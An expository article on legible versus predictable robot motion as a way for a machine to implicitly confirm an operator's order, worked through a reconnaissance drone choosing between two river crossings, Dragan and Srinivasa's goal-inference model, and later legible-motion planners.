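# Legible and predictable robot motion as implicit confirmation of intent

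## What does it mean for a robot's movement to confirm an order?

A person who watches a robot start to move can often work out where it is going before it gets there. Roboticists call motion legible when it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Both ideas come from research on robots that work beside people, at jobs like clearing a table together, but they also apply when someone gives a machine an order in ordinary words that could mean more than one thing. If the machine's first movements show how it has interpreted the order early enough for the person to step in, it has confirmed the order implicitly. It acts on its interpretation and leaves room for correction instead of asking for approval.

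Suppose an operator (the person who gives a reconnaissance drone its orders and can still correct or stop it) tells the drone to inspect "the northern crossing". The operator means a road bridge, but the map also shows a second river crossing to the north, a ford two kilometres east of the bridge. The order fits both, so the drone's software has to choose one. If it chooses the ford, the take-off will still look normal.

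The operator could find out where the drone will go from an explicit preview, a display or statement of the intended plan that comes before the machine acts. For example, a map could show a line from the launch site to the ford, with a button to release the drone. Or the operator could release the drone and watch the first part of the flight, redirecting it if it turns towards the ford and doing nothing if it heads for the bridge. Whether early flight can replace the preview for an operator with very little time is a harder question, and the answer depends on what a person can learn from movement.

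### Orders given as goals

An operator who flies a drone by joystick supplies every turn, so the drone has no interpretation of its own to confirm. Typing in a bridge's coordinates leaves room for little more than a wrong digit. The drone has to interpret the order when the operator names a goal and leaves it to work out how to get there. "Inspect the northern crossing" doesn't specify which crossing, which route, how low to fly or what counts as inspecting. Delegating these choices frees the operator to attend to something else, such as a second drone, but the drone may choose differently than the operator intended.

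(There is a halfway case, shared autonomy, in which a person steers while the machine infers the person's goal and helps reach it. There too the machine acts on a guess, this time about a goal that nobody has stated.)

When people delegate to each other, they often leave things out and rely on the listener to fill them in. *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing, discusses a phone call in which a travel agent asks a client what day in May they want to travel, and the client replies that they have a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The client hasn't named a travel day, so the agent has to infer that they must be at the meeting and, since people like to arrive the day before, should fly on the 11th. Later in the call the client does ask for the 11th, and the agent still repeats the date before going on to the flight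 details.

### How people check that they understood each other

That small repetition is part of what psychologists of language call grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as the process by which people in a conversation come to mutually believe that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for the purpose at hand. How much evidence of understanding people need depends on that purpose. They ask for less when gossiping than when one of them is writing down a telephone number.

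On their account, saying something is only half of a contribution. The partner then has to accept it by giving some evidence of having understood. Until that happens, the speaker may not have done what the words were meant to do. Their example is a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him, so Groucho has not introduced anybody. In the same sense, the operator who says "inspect the northern crossing" hasn't yet ordered an inspection of the bridge.

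Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that the speaker said anything, noticing without hearing it properly, hearing it correctly without understanding it, and understanding it. Evidence that a listener has reached one state is often not evidence that they have reached the next. Jurafsky and Martin give the example, taken from the design writer Donald Norman, of a lift button that lights up when someone presses it. The light shows a passenger that the lift has registered the call. Similarly, a drone that spins up its rotors on command shows the operator that the order arrived, but the rotors look the same whether the drone is about to fly to the bridge or the ford.

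Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or steady attention, because anyone who only waited for signs of trouble would often assume understanding with little justification. One of the most common positive signs is that the partner goes ahead with the relevant next turn. If A asks a question and B gives a fitting answer, the answer itself is the evidence that B understood. Because the answer is already the next step in the conversation, it also confirms understanding without an extra turn. If every "I understood you" needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation would ever finish.

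A drone that sets off after an order is doing something very like taking the next turn in a conversation, which is fairly weak evidence that it understood. Jurafsky and Martin repeat a ranking of such evidence from earlier work by Clark and Schaefer, from weakest to strongest: continued attention, the next contribution, an acknowledgement, a demonstration (putting what the speaker meant into other words) and verbatim repetition. The next contribution probably ranks so low because an action can fit a wrong reading of an order as well as the right one. Flying roughly north makes sense whether "the northern crossing" is the bridge or the ford.

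People have better tools when they are unsure which object a speaker means. They can describe the object again in different words, say its name in a questioning tone and wait, or point. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an experimenter asks a person with a photograph of a flower patch about the colour of "this flower". The person points at a flower, asks whether it is the one, and only then names the colour. Pointing works because it picks out one flower. For a drone, the nearest equivalent would be a heading that makes sense for the ford but not for the bridge.

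### "Did you say Boston?"

Engineers met the problem in telephone services, where software had to act on speech it might have misrecognised. In voice dialling, for example, a misheard name can lead to a call to the wrong person. *Interaction and feedback in a spoken language system* (1995) used a collaborative theory of human communication to decide what feedback a voice-dialling agent should give its user.

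When a caller asks a booking line for a flight to Boston, the system can reply "Did you say Boston?" This is explicit confirmation. The question only checks the destination, and the booking waits until the caller answers. The system can instead use implicit confirmation by asking "When do you want to fly to Boston?", which moves the booking along and lets the caller hear which destination the system understood. A caller who did say Boston names a day and may never notice having confirmed the destination.

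Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, described the same choice between explicit and implicit confirmation in Dutch train timetable services. An explicit question adds a turn, which callers may find annoying. Implicit confirmation is quicker and more fluent if the system has the right station. If the station is wrong, the caller is worse off than with a yes-or-no question, because they have to correct the station instead of answering the system's question about the time of travel. Krahmer and colleagues thought neither strategy was satisfactory alone. They suggested a system that confirms implicitly while the caller's replies amount to "go on" and switches to explicit questions when the replies start to look like "go back", for instance when the caller corrects or repeats something.

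They also distinguish two sources of error. A system can misrecognise a word, or it can recognise every word and fill a gap with a wrong default, such as assuming that the caller wants to travel today. The drone heading for the ford has made the second kind of mistake. Repeating the order word for word, the strongest evidence in Clark and Schaefer's ordering, would not expose it, because "the northern crossing" is exactly what the operator said. The drone would have to express its choice in terms that tell the two crossings apart.

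Movement differs from a spoken question in ways that limit the analogy between them.

The question "When do you want to fly to Boston?" confirms the destination by naming it. A drone's heading doesn't name a destination, so the operator has to infer it by weighing the candidate goals, which are the goals the operator thinks the drone might be pursuing. An operator who has forgotten that the ford exists has only the bridge as a candidate, and will take any northward flight as a flight to the bridge until the drone is quite far off course. An explicit preview that names the ford doesn't depend on the operator having thought of it.

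The booking line also stops and waits, so a caller who says nothing gets no ticket, whereas a drone in flight keeps flying if its operator says nothing. The operator could have watched the first minute and been satisfied, or could have been looking at another screen, and the drone can't tell which. If it treats silence as confirmation, it is accepting a lack of complaint as evidence of understanding, which Clark and Brennan say people ordinarily refuse to do.

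Signals also differ in reviewability, which is whether the receiver can check them again later. Speech fades as soon as it is spoken, while a letter or a plan drawn on a map can be looked at again. A drone's early movement fades like speech unless the operator's display keeps a track of where the drone has been.

### Functional, predictable and legible motion

How much an observer can infer from a robot's movement depends on how the robot moves. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) start by noting that most robot motion is purely functional, meaning that software plans it only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. This suits an industrial arm packing parts or a vacuum cleaner working by itself, but it is less suitable when somebody is watching and trying to make sense of the movement.

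"Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion" gives the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object that stands close to the right of a red one. A person who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight to the green object, so a straight reach is predictable. But a person who doesn't know the goal learns little from the first part of that reach, because a reach for the red object would start in much the same way. If the hand instead swings out to the right before closing in on the green object, the observer can tell the goal almost at once, because no sensible reach for the red object would begin like that. This motion is legible but less predictable, since someone who knew the goal would not have expected the detour.

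Handwriting illustrates the difference between legible and predictable motion. People who write legibly take care so that someone else can read the result, while people who write predictably use their usual scrawl. Dragan and Srinivasa note that nobody expects to find careful handwriting in a friend's diary.

A robot that moves as people expect makes its intentions clear when only one goal could explain the movement, but not when two objects are side by side. Earlier roboticists often assumed that moving as expected was enough. A mathematical model of how an observer infers a goal can be used to calculate how far such movement falls short of making the robot's intention clear.

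A functional route to the ford might take the drone west around a hill before cutting back. The operator would see it going west and think it was flying to the bridge, so functional motion can mislead. The predictable route is the straight line to the ford, and the legible one bears east early, further than it needs to. Confirmation needs legible motion because the operator is trying to tell which crossing the drone has chosen, and predictability assumes the operator already knows.

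The operator, however, meant the bridge, feels no doubt about the goal, and judges the flight against it. A drone that has understood correctly and flies legibly will swing out to the west to rule out the ford, but an operator who never thought of the ford may see it as wandering off course for no reason. Legible motion can confirm the order only if the observer has the other possible goal in mind or can think of it quickly.

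Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write that an AI agent with a model of what a person expects can either conform to those expectations or change them by explaining. Predictable motion conforms to expectations. If an operator meant the robot to take the bridge, a preview that announces "ford" changes the operator's expectation before the robot moves. Legible motion falls somewhere between, since it departs from what the person expects in order to inform them.

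### The commit point

Any confirmation is useful only while the operator can still act on it. The commit point is the moment after which nobody can undo a wrong action without unacceptable consequences. An operator who sees the drone heading for the ford before that point can redirect it to the bridge and lose only a little time. After that point, the operator learns of the mistake too late to correct it acceptably. Clark and Brennan make a related point about conversation: misunderstandings tend to snowball, so speakers want to repair them as quickly as they can, and some cannot be repaired.

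The commit point usually comes before arrival. Suppose the launch site lies ten kilometres south of the river, midway between the two crossings, and the drone flies at 20 metres a second. The flight takes a little over eight minutes. If people at the ford would notice a drone two kilometres away, and the operator must not alert them, the commit point comes after about eight kilometres, or a little under seven minutes. The straight routes to the bridge and the ford separate slowly. After one minute they are about 240 metres apart, which is a small gap on a map that has to show the whole area, but the operator has several more minutes to look again.

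If the launch site is instead three kilometres from the river, the routes separate faster, but the drone reaches the commit point after about a minute. Within that minute, the movement has to become clear enough to read, the operator has to be looking and decide that something is wrong, and the correction has to reach the drone. If the operator spends forty seconds of it on a radio call, even a very legible flight may not confirm the order in time. An explicit preview comes before launch, so it always precedes a commit point along the route, but it delays departure while the operator reads it.

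For some orders, the commit point is the launch. If the noise of take-off would reveal the operator's position, and the operator would accept that exposure for a look at the bridge but not for a look at the ford, then no part of the flight is early enough to serve as confirmation. The operator has to know which crossing the drone has chosen before it takes off.

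## How do legible and predictable motion differ?

A flight is legible if an operator can infer its destination by watching it, and predictable if it matches the flight they would expect knowing the destination.

### From action to goal, and from goal to action

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call these action-to-goal and goal-to-action inference. In their running example, an observer who interprets a friend's actions in a kitchen as making coffee expects a cup of coffee to appear, which is action-to-goal inference. The observer also expects the friend to fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a container, which is goal-to-action inference. If the friend reaches for the tea bags instead, the observer may infer that the goal is tea.

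The evidence alone never settles which goal an action serves or which action a goal will lead to. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Someone who wants coffee could in principle start by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely compare this to vision, where many arrangements of solid objects would cast the same flat image on the retina. The visual system picks one partly by assuming that light comes from above, and people interpreting actions also need some assumption.

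People might infer the goal of an action from memory, because the same action led to coffee last time. They might also imagine themselves in the other's place, which works best when the other has a similar body and similar habits. Csibra and Gergely propose that people expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows, so the likely goal is whichever end state the observed action would bring about efficiently. This inference also works for agents quite unlike the observer, and experiments have found that infants apply it to robots and to geometric shapes on a screen. It fails when the observer doesn't know the constraints. If a drone skirts a firing range that is missing from the operator's map, the operator may think the drone is flying somewhere else.

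In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the idea into a calculation. They showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes towards objects, and modelled the viewer as having a theory of how such agents plan. In that theory, each step carries a penalty proportional to its length, standing still also carries a penalty, and the agent usually, but not always, takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The theory gives the probability of each movement for a given goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the probability of each goal after a given movement. People's judgements supported an approximately rational inference of this kind, though Baker and colleagues limit the claim to their simplified displays.

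### Deriving the goal probability

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, built an observer model for robots on the same principle. It starts with a cost function, C, which gives each path a number that is lower the more efficient the path looks to the observer. The simplest choice is path length. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, gives the fullest derivation and mostly uses squared speed added up over the path, so the lowest-cost path is a straight line at constant speed. Either way, C describes what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's own planner minimises.

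A sensible observer expects something close to the cheapest path but isn't astonished by a slightly longer one. Dragan therefore supposes that the observer has only a rough expectation of how costly the path will be on average. Many probability distributions over paths fit that average, and Dragan takes the one that assumes nothing further, the maximum-entropy distribution. It makes costlier paths exponentially less likely:

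P(path) ∝ exp(−λ × C(path))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The multiplier λ sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Dragan includes λ in the cost, so it does not appear in the later formulas, but someone still has to choose its value.

Now let the robot start at S and travel as far as some point Q. For each candidate goal G, Bayes' rule gives:

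P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. P(S→Q | G) is how likely the observed stretch would be if G were the goal. To get it, Dragan and colleagues take all the paths from S to G that begin with the observed stretch, add up their probabilities, and divide by the total for all paths from S to G. They treat the probability of a whole path as the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the observed stretch separates from whatever comes after it:

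P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C(S→Q)) × [sum of exp(−C) over paths from Q to G] ÷ [sum of exp(−C) over paths from S to G]

These sums run over every possible path, which is too much to compute for an arm with many joints. Dragan and colleagues replace each sum with the contribution of its cheapest path, using a standard approximation called Laplace's method. If the cost is quadratic, as squared speed is, the error is a constant factor that doesn't depend on the goal. Writing V(Q, G) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the result is the goal probability:

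P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

Z makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to one. The fraction compares two routes to G: the best one that begins with the motion the observer has already seen, and the best possible one from the start. If the first is much longer than the second, G probably isn't the goal.

The formula gets simpler still, because the cost already spent, C(S→Q), is the same whichever goal the robot has. It cancels:

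P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

The exponent is now just the progress the robot has made towards G. An observer who follows this rule only asks how much nearer the robot has come to each goal, and doesn't care how it got to Q. A drone that flew two loops around the launch site on the way to Q would be exactly as informative as one that flew there directly. A person would more likely think that something was wrong with it. (Dragan also allows each goal to have its own cost function, and then the term no longer cancels.)

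### The two crossings in numbers

On a map marked in kilometres, the launch site is at (0, 0), the bridge at (−1, 10) and the ford at (1, 10). The drone has chosen the ford, and the operator thinks both crossings equally likely. The cost is path length, at 5 per kilometre. The formula is a rougher approximation here because length isn't a quadratic cost, but *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also computes the same goal probability with total path length as the cost.

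Both crossings are √(1² + 10²) = 10.050 km from the launch site, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path to the ford, the drone is at (0.5, 5). The ford is √(0.5² + 5²) = 5.025 km away and the bridge is √(1.5² + 5²) = 5.220 km away, a difference of 0.195 km. Multiplying the difference by 5 gives 0.976, and exp(0.976) is 2.65, so the ford is 2.65 times as likely as the bridge, with a probability of 2.65 ÷ 3.65, or about 0.73.

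Suppose the drone instead flies to the ford through (1.5, 5), a kilometre further east. At that point the ford is still 5.025 km away, but the bridge is now √(2.5² + 5²) = 5.590 km away. The difference of 0.565 km gives an exponent of 2.826, so the ford is 16.9 times as likely as the bridge and has a probability of about 0.94. The whole flight is 5.220 + 5.025 = 10.245 km long, 0.195 km longer than the straight one. At 20 metres a second, the detour adds about ten seconds.

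The bend works because it makes the wrong crossing look much less plausible and the right one only a little less plausible. The table compares the best flight through each halfway point with the direct flight of 10.050 km.

| | Through (0.5, 5) | Through (1.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance if going to the ford | 0 km | 0.195 km |
| Extra distance if going to the bridge | 0.195 km | 0.760 km |
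| Relative likelihood if going to the ford | 1 | 0.377 |
| Relative likelihood if going to the bridge | 0.377 | 0.022 |
| Probability of the ford | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The flight looks about 2.7 times less likely as a trip to the ford and about 17 times less likely as a trip to the bridge.

The early minutes are less impressive than the halfway point, which is five kilometres out. One minute after launch, the model gives the ford a probability of 0.53 on the straight path and 0.60 on the bent one, little better than a coin toss. The probability passes 0.9 after nearly six minutes on the straight path and a little under four on the bent one. If the commit point is two kilometres short of the ford, the operator has about fifty seconds from then to step in on the straight path and about three minutes on the bent one. The bend therefore gives the operator about two more minutes and adds ten seconds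 of flying, which is well worth it if the numbers are right.

The halfway figures depend heavily on λ, assumed here to be 5 per kilometre. Nobody has measured it for people who watch drones on a map. At 1 per kilometre, the figures fall to 0.55 for the straight path and 0.64 for the bent one, so even the bent path reveals little about the drone's goal. At 20 per kilometre, the straight path already gives 0.98, so there is no need to bend it.

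The equal prior is just as questionable for an operator who has given an order. Dragan assumes a uniform prior but notes that the task context could supply a better one. Here the operator meant the bridge and expects the drone to go there. With a prior of 0.95 on the bridge, the probability of the ford at the halfway point is 0.12 on the straight path and 0.47 on the bent one. Two kilometres from the ford, they are 0.62 and 0.87. The legible flight is still much better, but it has to overcome the operator's confidence in the bridge as well as the geometry, and on these numbers it hasn't quite done so by the commit point.

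### The two scores

To compare whole paths, Dragan and colleagues give each one two scores. The predictability score is:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

The most efficient path has the highest predictability score. The drone's raw scores are tiny (around 10⁻²² for the straight flight), so only their ratio is useful. The bent flight is 0.38 times as predictable as the straight one.

The legibility score follows the probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole movement, and averages it with a weight f(t) that is larger at the start:

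Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight then falls steadily to zero on arrival, and the first half of the movement carries three quarters of the total. With that weight and constant speed, the straight flight to the ford scores about 0.65 and the bent one about 0.77. (A plain average would give 0.75 and 0.85, since both flights are easy to read near the end.)

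Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the choice of f changes which path scores best, by moving the exaggeration earlier or later. Under T − t, clear motion still adds a little to the drone's score in the last two kilometres, when the operator can no longer intervene. If the motion is meant to confirm an order while the operator can still correct it, the planner could set f to zero after the commit point.

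The same scores apply to robot arms, where the differences can be modest. Dragan and Srinivasa scored two reaches by HERB, a two-armed research robot. As in the drone example, the reach that swung out to the side was less predictable (0.42 versus 0.54) and more legible, though only slightly (0.67 versus 0.63).

The most probable path to a goal may not make that goal the most probable one given the path. Dragan explains this by the different comparisons involved. A robot planning a predictable path to the ford compares it only with other paths to the ford. A robot planning a legible path also chooses among paths, but it has to account for an observer who is choosing among goals. A legible path should therefore make little sense for any other goal, and the most natural path to the ford can fail this test because it may be nearly as natural for the bridge.

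### When the two agree

Predictable motion is already legible when the goals lie far apart. If the crossings were twenty kilometres apart, at (−10, 10) and (10, 10), and a drone flew straight to the eastern one, the probability that it was heading there would reach 0.998 within a minute, so a detour would gain nothing. Legibility and predictability conflict when the goals lie close together as seen from the starting point, because much of the best path to one is then nearly the best path to the other.

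Legibility depends on distance as well as angle. If the map is ten times smaller, so that the crossings are 200 metres apart and a kilometre away, and the cost stays at 5 per kilometre, the halfway probability on the straight path drops from 0.73 to 0.52. A drone going to the other crossing would have flown only about twenty metres out of its way to be there, so being there is very weak evidence of which crossing a drone is heading for. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same effect for their own cost function, with the robot needing to exaggerate more when the reach is shorter.

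The properties also coincide when the goal lies between others. Suppose there is a third crossing at (0, 10), between the bridge and the ford, and the drone is flying there. Any swing to the east makes the ford more likely and any swing to the west makes the bridge more likely, so the straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible. It still isn't very legible. Halfway along it, the model gives the middle crossing a probability of 0.39, against 0.33 for a blind guess, and two kilometres from the crossing it gives only 0.56. Bending the path through (0.5, 5) lowers the halfway figure to 0.36 and makes the ford the most likely goal. In a case like this, the operator can't learn much about the goal from the drone's flight before the commit point, but a line on the map before launch would show it at once.

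### What the model takes for granted

The formula divides all the probability among a list of candidate goals, so a goal that isn't on the list gets none, however the robot moves. The robot's list may also differ from the observer's. The list leaves out the possibility that the robot is pursuing none of these goals or has broken down, which becomes important when the robot exaggerates its motion too much. Baker and colleagues tested models in which an agent could change its goal on the way or pass through a subgoal first, whereas Dragan's robot has one goal from start to finish. A drone that flies west to pick up a radio signal before turning for the ford would badly mislead an observer who used Dragan's formula.

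Later researchers have mostly kept the list of candidate goals. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), which studies robots passing people in hallways, allows in principle for context such as the map, earlier behaviour or task cues, but its implementation uses only the candidate goals and the cost of the path so far. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a looser framework, in which a robot can aim to leave the observer with no more than a set number of possible goals. That might suit an operator who only needs to know that a drone isn't heading for the one dangerous place.

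The observer and the robot also have to agree on what counts as efficient. Suppose the drone saves battery by following a valley floor while the operator, looking at a flat map, expects a straight line. Then a sensible flight looks like a detour, and the operator thinks the drone is more likely to be heading for whichever crossing the valley bends towards. Dragan suggests that a robot could learn the cost function from people who demonstrate the movements they expect, though this gets harder as the number of joints grows. Designers have usually written the observer model by hand, according to *SLOT-V* (2022), which tries to learn it from labelled examples instead. Some handmade models account for where the observer stands and what blocks their view. If the operator sees the drone as a dot on a map, such a model would rule out climbing or descending as a signal.

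Finally, the legibility score assumes that the operator is watching from the start, because it gives the most weight to the early minutes. An operator who first looks at the halfway point does fine if they can see the whole track, because the goal probability depends only on where the drone started and where it is now. Without the track, they can judge only by the movement they see from then on, and this makes the legible, bent path harder to read than the straight one. The drone on the bent path is by then heading back west, towards the ford but also somewhat towards the bridge. When it has covered half of the remaining distance, the model's probability for the ford is 0.81, compared with 0.85 on the straight path.

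## How is legible motion produced, and how much exaggeration is too much?

A legibility score can rank existing flight paths, but a drone heading for the ford needs software that can generate a legible one. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) introduced a method that starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps to make it easier to read. They published the full derivation a year later.

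### Bending the path

The software stores the path as a list of waypoints and starts from the cheapest path, which for the drone is the straight line. In each round it works out how moving every waypoint slightly would change the legibility score, and then moves them all in the direction that raises it most:

new path = old path + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × (gradient of the legibility score)

The gradient gives a direction for each waypoint. A larger η makes the steps smaller, which is safer because the gradient is only accurate close to the current path. M spreads a push on one waypoint along the rest of the path, so the path curves instead of spiking at that waypoint.

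With two equally likely goals and squared speed as the cost, the push on each waypoint is proportional to:

P × (1 − P) × f(t) × (G* − G′)

P is the probability that the observer model assigns to the true goal, G*, when the robot reaches that waypoint. G′ is the other goal, and f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. For the drone, G* − G′ points due east, from the bridge to the ford, wherever the drone is. The early waypoints are pushed hardest, because f(t) is large there and P is still close to a half. The launch site and the ford stay fixed, so the flight path bulges to the east.

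Exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation, and some earlier roboticists had written such principles into their software by hand. In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, exaggeration follows from the math without a separate rule, because moving away from the wrong goal is the quickest way to make that goal less probable.

The same arithmetic puts no limit on the bulge. P × (1 − P) shrinks as P approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so another push east always raises the score a little. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable in this two-goal case. The drone example behaves the same way when the cost is path length at 5 per kilometre:

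| Flight to the ford through | Extra flying time | Probability of the ford at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 5) | 10 seconds | 0.94 |
| (3, 5) | 1 minute | 0.994 |
| (5, 5) | 3 minutes | 0.9991 |
| (10, 5) | 9½ minutes | 0.9999 |

The model ranks the last row first, although that flight takes more than twice as long as the direct one and any operator would assume that the drone had failed. The model makes such a flight to the ford about 10⁻²⁵ times as likely as the straight one. It still ranks first because a flight to the bridge by that route is even less likely, and a breakdown isn't among the model's candidate goals.

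### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a trust region, a limit on how far legible motion may depart from the expected path before the observer model stops being reliable. They set it as a ceiling, β, on the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low:

C(path) ≤ β

While the path is under the ceiling, the software updates it as before. Once the path reaches the ceiling, the software removes the part of each step that would raise the cost, so the path can still change shape, for example by bending earlier, but its cost can't rise. If the operator accepts a flight 5% longer than the direct one, the drone could swing out to about (2.1, 5), where the model gives the ford a probability of 0.98. The ceiling keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model fails, but doesn't change the model itself.

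To find out where that happens, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a simulated dot moving towards one of two goals. Of the seven paths they made, one was the most efficient path, with no exaggeration, and the other six had exaggeration limits that doubled at each step from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 after dropping incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one path in a video slowed to 28 seconds and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came.

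The limit clearly affected the legibility scores, accounting for about a fifth of their variation. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most efficient path. The average score was highest at a limit of 40.

Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall again at the largest limits, but in this test it didn't fall significantly. The scores showed that with a very large limit, people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived. People willing to guess could identify the goal immediately from the dot's large swing to one side, and everyone else could identify it when the dot arrived, so the test couldn't detect confusion in between.

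A follow-up therefore had 90 people watch the first half of a path, guess the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confident wrong guesses lowered the path's score. This time the limit of 40 beat both the most efficient path and the limit of 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, probably a slip for 0.045, since the reported test statistic is large enough to be significant.) People who saw the path with the limit of 320 were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal, and this was the stronger result.

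An operator deciding whether to recall a drone halfway is in much the same position as the people in the follow-up. If the flight is so odd that the operator suspects a fault, they may recall a drone that understood the order. But the evidence comes from people with nothing at stake watching a dot on a screen with two goals. The limit of 40 also doesn't carry over to other scenes, because it depends on the units of the cost function and the distances involved. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest setting the limit from how ambiguous the scene is, or learning it from the person watching. They suspect it should be tighter for a human body, because people seem to lose confidence when a human moves even slightly oddly.

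### What the original method has to know

To plan a motion, the method needs the list of candidate goals, the cost function that the observer has in mind, the trust region, and the cost of the lowest-cost path from any point to each goal. The last of these determines the computation time. If a simple formula gives it, as when the cost function is squared speed, the method runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. Obstacles usually rule out such a formula, so the software has to approximate the path cost.

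Even when the cost function penalises closeness to an obstacle, the optimiser still incurs some of that penalty to make the goal clearer, so the legible path runs much nearer to the obstacle than people would expect. A drone planner of this kind would need a hard minimum distance from a mast or a hillside, in addition to the trust region. The search can also get stuck on a path that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the result can depend on the starting path.

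The cost function is the hardest of these inputs to supply, because people disagree about what an efficient movement looks like for a given robot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest having the robot learn the function from demonstrations, or letting people get used to the robot. Their preliminary results suggest that familiarity helps when the motion is already fairly natural, and helps much less when it isn't.

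### Learning the observer model

Researchers usually test legible motion by showing people a movement and asking them to guess the goal. The share of people who guess each goal measures what observers infer, so in principle software could learn the observer model from it. *SLOT-V* does this with a small neural network that, given a position and one candidate goal, estimates how strongly passing through that position suggests that goal. Adding up the estimates along a path gives a score for each goal, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

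*SLOT-V* was designed to learn from human guesses, but its published training used none. The network learned from 100,000 simulated reaches by a robot arm over a table of cubes, with labels from four existing hand-written formulas, including Dragan's. It reproduced those labels with an accuracy between 0.875 and 1.0 on test reaches, even with numbers of cubes that were not in its training. It can handle a new number of cubes because it scores each goal separately, so adding a cube only adds another score.

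That is good evidence that the network could replace the formulas, but not that it matches people any better than the formulas do, since it learned from them. Training *SLOT-V* to 80% accuracy also took about 10,000 different examples, which its paper calls too many for people to label by hand. A rival learning method needed ten times more. As a compromise where safety matters, the paper suggests keeping an explicit formula and learning only a few of its numbers. For an operator watching drones, that might mean learning λ, how strictly the operator expects efficiency, from a few dozen guesses.

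### Replanning on the move

The original method plans the whole path at once and assumes that the observer sees all of it. Neither suits a robot waiter, which has to avoid people who may be looking elsewhere. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) builds legibility into a local planner, which plans only the next stretch of movement and replans as the scene changes.

Legibot first works out the stretch of path that an ordinary planner would choose for each candidate goal. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel resembles that of the true goal's stretch and differs from the others. It ignores any part of the path outside the observer's field of view, which it assumes is 120 degrees wide, and penalizes leaving that view. It needs the candidate goals, a map of obstacles, and the observer's position and heading, which the robot estimates with its camera and laser scanner. Amirian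 and colleagues ran it in real time on Pepper, a commercial service robot, after replacing its processor with a small 15-watt computer.

Legibot has no trust region to limit its exaggeration. From the launch site, the routes to the bridge and the ford point about six degrees either side of north. The heading that best resembles the ford route while differing from the bridge route is due east, nearly at right angles to the way the drone needs to go. Only the planner's other cost terms, such as distance to the goal, turn the drone north, and a designer has to weight these against legibility. Amirian and colleagues call this balance an open problem and report that the legibility term can make the robot zig-zag.

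Amirian and colleagues tested the legible planner in an online study, in which 132 participants watched video of a simulated restaurant from a customer's viewpoint. Each participant saw either the legible planner or the ordinary one. After each of the first three quarters of the robot's path, they said whether it was coming to them or going to the other customer, or that they weren't sure. The legible planner did significantly better in the first two quarters, with no detectable difference in the third. On a score from 0 to 1 that gave most weight to the first quarter, its 95% interval was 0.75 to 0.85, against 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary planner. Amirian and colleagues had hoped for 0.8 or more and conclude that the motion was legible but not highly so. They also ran the planner on a real Pepper robot in a laboratory, but did not ask observers to judge it.

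Other work builds legibility into controllers that choose one small movement at a time. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* adds a reward for movements that make the robot's chosen intent more probable, and *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) does something similar for a robot that must reveal its guess about a person's goal while that person steers.

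### A dial for expressiveness

More recent generators learn from example movements. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement through a series of small corrections, which a designer can steer. *Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu) trains such a model on human demonstrations, so nobody has to write a cost function. It steers each movement towards the true goal and away from the other one, and someone has to tune the steering strength by hand.

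*Legibility Diffuser* aims for the most legible movement it can produce. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) add a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. They generated a large, varied set of curves from a start point to a goal, scored each for legibility and ranked them. They trained one model to produce a rough path of eight points for any value of the setting, and a second to turn that path into robot actions.

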